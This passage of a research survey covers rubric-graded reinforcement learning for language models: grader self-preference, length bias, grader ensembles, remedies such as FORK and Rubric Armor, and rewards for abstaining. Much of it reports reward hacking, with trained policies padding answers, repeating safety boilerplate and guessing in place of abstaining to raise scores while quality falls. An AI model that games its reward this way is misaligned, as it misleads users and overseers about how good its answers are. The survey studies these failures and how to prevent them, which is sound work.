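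To test the first explanation, nine graders guessed which responses were their own. On code, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and too small on IFEval to rule out chance. This is only a correlation. A grader may label a program as its own because the program looks correct, and pass it for the same reason.

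Familiarity was a weaker explanation. Among the responses most predictable to each grader, the ratio on code was still 1.48, when it should have been close to 1 if familiar wording were the only cause. Few of the graders' own responses were unpredictable to them, so the test provides little evidence about less predictable responses.

More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference either. On IFEval, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason at a set level of effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1.0 to about 1.6.

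### Model-written text against expert writing

Graders may also favour model-written text in general, including text from a rival company's model. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then graded each pair by choosing between the replacement and the original. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which graded.

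Rubrics made this worse. When the graders used rubrics produced with instructions from GPT-5.6, they scored the replacement higher every time. The researchers found that these rubrics tended to be long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. Human authors leave much of that material to other parts of the paper, but the models tended to summarise the whole paper in the section, which met more of the criteria.

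These percentages show a bias only if the originals were better, which the researchers assume because experts wrote them. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports expert rankings for a similar task, writing literature reviews. The experts ranked human drafts first. A Qwen model acting as grader gave the human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, so the grader almost never preferred the human draft. Its scores followed the experts' moderately well on how much of the literature a review covered, but poorly on how well the review supported its claims.

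The Meta team tried to fix this by learning better rubrics from expert writing, starting with 52 sections from 13 papers. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics to make the originals outscore the replacements by as much as possible. On five papers held back for checking, the replacements led by 4.2 points at first, but after five revisions the originals led by 2.8. The new rubrics rewarded selecting material and keeping to the section's purpose.

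This method could produce rubrics that detect machine writing instead of judging quality. To test this, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's sections with human writing of high, medium and low quality. The human writing led by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively. The lead should shrink in this way if the rubrics measure quality, but even the low-quality human writing scored higher than GPT-5.6's, so the rubrics may still be partly detecting machine writing.

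The team then used the learned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. Its score for writing paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human original gets 10. Its score on Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, which the team attributes partly to a weak grader. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), team member Jason Weston announced that "we've solved the AI slop problem".

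The human evidence for that claim consists of 38 blind comparisons between the trained model and the untrained one. The researchers preferred the trained model 16 times out of 18 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times out of 20 on stories. The margins are large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the researchers had designed the method themselves, and they didn't compare the trained model with the experts it was supposed to match.

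### Length and order

Graders also tend to prefer longer responses, partly because they can meet more criteria. When the Meta team set no word limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured how response length changes in training in *Judging the Judges* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics with one of five graders. Before training, 4% of its responses reached the 4,000-character limit. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, 97% did, and the cut-off responses scored lower than the untrained model's. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, 43% reached the limit. A length penalty reduced that to 0.2% and raised the score slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

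Length and self-preference can also reinforce each other. In the code experiment by Pombal and colleagues, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the graders' own programs and 5.3 for the longest.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a response because of its position, such as being shown first. It affects pairwise comparisons but not rubric scores for single responses. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, as Pombal and colleagues and the Meta team did. Pombal and colleagues recorded a tie if the two runs gave different winners.

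### When the grader supplies the reward

Self-preference distorts a ranking of different models, but it doesn't necessarily distort training, because GRPO cancels any bonus that a grader gives equally to all of a policy's responses.

The harm comes from favouritism that varies between responses. Suppose a policy writes two faulty programs, and its grader is a copy of the same model. The grader detects the mistake in the first program but misses the one in the second, which it would have made itself. The second program gets the higher score, so training makes that kind of mistake more likely. A grader from another model family might detect it. Similarly, if a grader gives extra credit to responses in its own style, even an unrelated policy could learn to imitate that style.

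This argument rests on how graders behave on finished responses. Pombal and colleagues didn't train any models. They expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and make training stall sooner, but they leave testing this to future work.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues provide the closest evidence from training. They scored each trained policy on HealthBench twice, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with GLM-5.3-Flash, a grader from a different family.

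| Grader used in training | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | −0.7 |

The policies trained with GPT graders lost the most when a model outside the GPT family scored them. They seem to have learned something that GPT graders reward and GLM doesn't. When GPT-4o-mini scored the policies, the one trained with it appeared level with the one trained with DeepSeek, but GLM scored the DeepSeek-trained policy more than two points higher. Testing a policy with a grader from the same family as its training grader can therefore hide an important difference.

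All these policies started from the same Qwen model, and only one grader in the table, Qwen3-235B, is related to it. That grader produced neither the best policy nor the worst. Graders also differ in ability, so one related grader isn't enough to separate the effect of being related from the effect of ability.

Goel and colleagues and the DR Tulu team both trained policies with graders built on the same model as the policy, and the policies improved. The graders had shortcomings, but these may have arisen because the graders were too weak, not because they favoured their own writing. A clear test would be to train policies from two model families, using equally accurate graders from both families for each policy.

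### Do several graders cancel out each other's bias?

Using a group of graders from different companies, a common proposal for averaging out their individual preferences, fails when the graders share a mistake, as it does with factual errors.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five graders, one from each model family. On code, the vote reduced the ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval the ratios mostly fell too, but none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance. Since GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, the remaining 4.2 probably comes largely from mistakes in its code that are hard for any grader to detect.

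The graders made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict on tests that all twelve models' programs had failed, where "failed" was the only correct verdict. Using accurate graders reduced self-preference more than adding graders from more model families did. Dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most also reduced self-preference on IFEval.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their results against the votes of a reference panel. Liu, Harrington and colleagues instead used two graders to supply the training reward. Both graders rated each response against the whole rubric, and the researchers compared several ways of combining the ratings.

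| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

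Plain averaging did worse than using only the better of the two graders. Weighting the graders by confidence didn't solve the problem either. This method uses the probabilities that a grader assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 to calculate the mean and variance of its rating, then gives the grader a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one grader gives a 90% probability to 4 and 10% to 5, while the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their mean ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.7, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

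The gain over the best single grader appeared only when the researchers also dropped disputed responses. If the two ratings of a response differed by more than 1.2 points, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. This set its advantage to zero, so training did not make the response more or less likely. The final policy also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring, 2.3 points ahead of the best policy trained with a single grader.

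The method is sensitive to how much disagreement it allows. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, on 1,000 test prompts, the policy scored 0.314 when no responses were dropped and 0.330 with the chosen limit. With a slightly looser limit, which dropped only 2% of responses, it scored 0.273. Dropping so few responses seems unlikely to do that much damage, so differences between training runs may explain part of these results. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the method scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, a difference that could have been due to chance.

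The disputed responses also show why averaging failed. In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed responses. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric's essential item required the response to say no, but the response said overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Averaging the ratings would give about 3.5, a middling reward for a response with a serious fault. Dropping the response is better, but then the policy isn't penalised for a mistake that one grader caught.

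Neither averaging nor dropping helps when the graders make the same mistake. In the Meta experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both usually preferred model-written sections to the experts' originals. If the originals were better, a reward that combined the two graders would often keep the error, because they wouldn't disagree in a way that exposed it.

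## Why can answers get worse while rubric scores rise?

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer. A rubric's author can list the points a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be wrong, confusing or too long. In the bicarbonate example, a response could put ten paragraphs about the causes of acidosis before the recommended dose and still get the same score. Neither a better grader nor the Rubric Dropout method of Yang and colleagues solves this problem, because neither adds criteria for the faults that the rubric omits.

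### The same answers, judged with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in their medical run with the strong grader, where grading mistakes were least likely to explain it. They had the same panel of three frontier models compare the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final trained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

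The judges and the answers were the same both times, so the reversal comes from what the judges had to look for. Removing ties and taking majority votes left 432 prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of them, while the opposite happened on only 8.

The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, without the rubric. The last column shows the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

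| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness was the only quality that clearly improved. A stronger grader reduced the decline in overall quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. The judges' preferences were closest to even in science with the strong grader, but they still preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

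The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The judges were told to count false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims is false. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, making it about 2.8 times as long. If the original answer made 20 claims and one was false, the longer answer would contain about three false claims at the same error rate, and its rating would drop from 5 to 3.

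Mahmoud and colleagues' count of claims fits this explanation. Hard prompts have both low scores and many errors, which hides the pattern when all prompts are pooled, so they compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was not correlated with meeting those criteria (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall, but a patient who reads more false claims is still worse off.

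### Criteria that ask for content and criteria that forbid it

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 rubric criteria for these prompts by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as the earlier example about plasma volume in pregnancy. Only 8.6% was for criteria that forbid something or require the grader to check that the answer is true.

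This imbalance arises partly because a model that writes a rubric from a good answer can easily turn each fact in that answer into a criterion, but the answer doesn't list mistakes to penalize. RubricHub, which supplied these rubrics, also leaves out criteria with negative weights because graders judge them poorly.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
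| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on safety advice, which it can often supply by ending every answer with the same sentence about seeing a doctor. It improved much less on specific statements, which require medical knowledge, and got slightly worse at avoiding what the rubrics forbid.

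All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second policy on more balanced rubrics, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained only one policy in each setting, and their judges were models told to rate an answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the result with newer models and three training runs per setting, but disputes the explanation. It measures real quality with criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on an ordinary weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When the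 prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

The paper attributes the mismatch to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

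They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same criteria, word for word, but combined the verdicts in other ways.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

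Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since answers that were 42% shorter scored barely higher on the physicians' criteria. Combining the verdicts differently recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group of criteria and adds a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric scored 36.8, no better than the single rating.

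More than half of the loss therefore remained whichever way the researchers added up the verdicts. According to the paper, ProRubric still rewards added material, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The two explanations are compatible, since a weighted sum makes padding an easy way to earn points and a rubric without prohibitions doesn't penalize it.

The same kind of training lowered scores on held-out criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Two judges that weren't given a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that a model trained on writing may work new material into a text, while one trained on medicine just appends it.

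### Charging for every unneeded sentence

If the rubric measures only what an answer includes, one remedy is to measure separately how much of the answer deserves to be there. Ryu and colleagues do this with a reward called FORK, published in October 2026. For each answer, the grader

1. splits the text into units of about a sentence, leaving out greetings and headings;
2. decides whether each unit is needed, using the credit method described earlier;
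3. decides whether each unit is factually correct;
4. calculates precision P, the share of units that are both needed and correct;
5. calculates coverage C, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two:

r = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2PC / (P + C). If either P or C is close to zero, so is the reward.

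Response A from the bicarbonate example covers 0.75 of the rubric but doesn't explain why the first dose is so small. Suppose four of its five sentences are needed and correct. One new version adds the missing explanation in a single sentence. Another adds the explanation and nine unnecessary sentences.

| Version | Needed and correct | Precision | Coverage | FORK reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
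| Response A | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| With the explanation | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| With the explanation and padding | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The ordinary rubric score equals coverage, so it gives the last two versions the same reward, while FORK scores them differently. But FORK ranks the padded version below the original, even though only the padded version explains an important safety point. How much padding a reader should tolerate for such a point depends on the question, but β is the same for every question.

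Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with FORK and several alternatives. GPT-5.4 scored the trained models' answers on the medical test set. The win rate comes from comparing their answers with the original model's without a rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
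| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on prohibitions | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Holistic preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The policy trained on the standard rubric almost always lost to the model it started from. Training limited its answers to 2,000 tokens, or very roughly 9,000 characters, so it was probably using nearly the whole limit. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen" and then started again with more detail, several times.

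Adding two general criteria barely helped. One required every part of the answer to be needed, and the other required every claim to be correct. Under each, one fault lowers the score as much as ten, as with the criterion against falsehoods in the earlier worked example, and the two criteria share the total score with about 30 others in a typical rubric.

In a simpler version of FORK, Ryu and colleagues asked nearly the same two questions about each sentence and weighted the resulting precision and coverage equally. The win rate rose to 44.0%. Replacing the direct question about need with the credit method raised it further, to 68.0%.

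With the holistic preference reward, the grader compares each answer with one from the original model, judging coverage, need and correctness together instead of using a formula for precision. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The final test makes nearly the same comparison, so this reward's high win rate is to be expected. When the judge's instructions were worded differently, it did slightly better than FORK on HealthBench, winning 89.4% of comparisons to FORK's 88.6%. But its coverage was five points lower, so FORK's main advantage is that it keeps more of the required content.

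FORK does lose some coverage, though. In science, with β set to 1.25, it raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% and reduced coverage by only one point. On ResearchQA, where breadth matters more, coverage fell from 64.4 to 58.9.

On the seven-point scale for factual correctness, training with the standard rubric lowered the original model's rating from 4.90 to 3.77. With FORK, the rating was 4.81, so FORK undid most of the damage but didn't make answers more accurate than the original model's. A model judged the answers, and the main win rates come from the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favour short, accurate answers. FORK's win rate on the medical test set was even higher under the second set of instructions, at 84.8%, but Ryu and colleagues report no comparison judged by humans.

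### Writing criteria for excellent answers

FORK accepts an incomplete rubric and adds a second measurement to it. Other researchers try to improve the rubric itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from an argument about which omissions matter most. With a KL penalty of strength k, the ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r/k)

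where r is the reward. Suppose the rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.1. After training, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards then makes up 63% of what the policy writes. Mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter, because the policy stops writing them, whereas mistakes in ranking the best answers affect most of its output.

This argument wrongly assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so that two equally good answers always get the same reward. Padding can raise the reward while the answer stays the same or gets worse.

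Zhang and colleagues apply this idea by collecting answers to each prompt from 16 strong models. They score the answers with the current rubric, take the top two, and have GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to tell those two apart. They repeat these steps several times.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind a patient's eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one calls for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Under a revised rubric that includes the scan, the answer that calls for it scores 25 out of 27 and the other scores 22.

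Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base on general, medical and financial prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

| Rubric used in training | General | Medicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with two good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
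| Revised with two excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised four times with excellent, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so these win rates partly reflect how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both roles so that a mismatch between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't affect the comparison. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

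In longer training runs, policies trained on the revised rubrics improved for longer but eventually declined too. One reason may be that the revisions mostly add to what an answer should include. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes to the medical rubrics, only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. RubricHub's last stage works in much the same way, yet the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on its rubrics still got worse by the judges' ratings. Comparing two excellent answers can show what the weaker one lacks, but neither is likely to contain the padding that a policy develops later.

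### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric by having a model try to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric preserves the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

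In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location, which catches this error, but an answer could still get the city's population, river or history wrong. Each such error would need its own criterion, and the method can find only the defects that the attacking model produces.

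This method produces better rubrics for choosing between finished answers. On nine test sets, GPT-4.1-mini used rubrics written by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

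The rubrics stayed short, with between four and five criteria on one group of test sets, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

The researchers tested the rubrics in training with 2,000 chatbot requests and three small policies. The policies trained with RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.9 to 33.6, while the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics raised it to 31.9.

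The researchers acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Even ordinary rubrics, written directly from the prompt, improved that model slightly, to 30.2. Since they didn't make answers worse on these requests, the experiment can't show whether RubricArmor prevents the decline seen in medicine.

### Requiring evidence for each point

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examines cases where a poor rubric and a poor grader are hard to tell apart. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit. This mistake is more likely when the criterion is worded as "considers the patient's location" than when it is worded as "asks for the patient's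 location".

To test how often credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied that criterion. As graders, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

Their method changes both the grading and the rubric. For each criterion, the grader gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for whether the answer

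- meets the requirement;
- contains the required information or action;
- has evidence to support it.

Only the lowest of the three scores counts. Two further scores, U and Q, apply to the whole answer. U measures how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and the rubric reward can't exceed it. The capped reward is then multiplied by (1 + Q) / 2, where Q is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a rubric score of 0.8, a U of 0.5 and a Q of 0.6 gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Unlike the general criteria in Ryu and colleagues' experiment, these scores reduce the reward for the whole answer, though Q can reduce it by at most half.

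The policy also earns points if a small model can answer factual questions correctly after reading the policy's response. Between training stages, the system gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, but accepts a new wording only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a reference panel without changing what the criterion requires.

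Fan and Yoon tested the method on four medical benchmarks, two of which include images. PubMedQA consists of research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, so accuracy on it doesn't depend on a rubric.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

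MetaRubric's gains over GRPO with a fixed rubric are large, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, comes within two points of MetaRubric for every model. With only one training run per setting, differences that small could be due to chance.

The final, improved rubric also did little when Fan and Yoon used it for a new training run. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 9.0 after training on that rubric alone and 13.0 with the full method. They suggest that the rubric has to change along with the policy's errors. But the full method also includes evidence checks, and removing them lowered the score by 1.2 points. They kept the multiplier for relevance and concision in every version they compared, so they did not measure its effect on padding.

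## Can a graded reward teach a model to say it does not know?

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can guess or say so, and most rewards favour guessing. The problem is easiest to study with short questions that have one right answer, because a checker can sort every response into right, wrong or "I don't know". Several teams have trained models on such questions with rewards that give "I don't know" its own value or that score the model's stated confidence. These rewards are graded, but they don't use a rubric's list of criteria, and they need a known answer for every training question.

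### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist after training partly because the usual scoring rewards them. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even with a 1% chance, guessing has the higher average score. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better.

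More generally, let q be the chance of being right and λ the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering earns

q − λ(1 − q)

on average, which is above 0 only when q is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty must therefore be t / (1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

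"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mainly proposes stating the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for wrong answers in the questions of existing benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers only right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

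This arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce it. The model also needs some way to estimate how likely it is to be right.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models abstain before and after training with a reward for right answers. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems and tested them on problems that were unanswerable because, for example, a key number was missing. On one test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets, and the researchers call this loss the *hallucination tax*.

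As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini. "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused to answer 90% of new unanswerable problems of the same kind, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K's school math problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused to answer only 1% of the new unanswerable problems.

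A model can learn to abstain without a graded reward, as long as "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer. The all-or-nothing fact check of Chen, Asai and colleagues, which gives only 0 or 1 and also rewards abstention, cut wrong short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%.

But the remedy teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, not gaps in its own knowledge. If a problem has an answer that the model can't find, "I don't know" still earns 0, while a guess can earn a reward. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that only 87% were unanswerable, so training sometimes penalised a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also learned to refuse 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions almost entirely in maths, so they could have missed the model refusing ordinary factual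 questions as well.

### A third value for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the same three rewards on every question: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Both versions used GRPO, and a language model compared each answer with the known correct one.

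The two rewards differ most on questions the policy can't answer. Suppose every response in a group is either wrong or "I don't know". The binary reward gives them all −1, so the group provides no training signal. The three-valued reward makes abstaining more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the average reward rises above 0, the reward for abstaining, and training makes abstaining less likely.

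Wei and colleagues trained on questions from CRAG, a benchmark where the model receives retrieved documents, and tested on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right when it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
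| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

The three-valued reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the binary reward. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if wrong answers are easy to check. Without retrieved documents, the binary reward raised the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-valued reward cut it to 20.5%.

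Larger models benefited too. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% with no loss of right ones.

The reward for abstaining determines how cautious the model becomes. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and "I don't know" earns a, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for a, which give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As predicted, the trained model abstained more on CRAG as a increased, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

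*TIAR* (2026) objects that the standard three-valued reward fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, no matter how hard the questions are. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes setting the penalty for a wrong answer by how serious the error would be. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would need to be 99% confident before answering.

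### Models that stop answering

A penalty for errors can also teach a model to refuse almost everything. Wei and colleagues saw this when they replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple program. The trained policy gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but it gave almost no right ones either. Programs are often safer judges elsewhere in this field, but this one probably rejected right answers with unexpected wording. If a policy is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts only three quarters of those right answers, the policy's measured accuracy is 45%, so it does better under this reward by abstaining.

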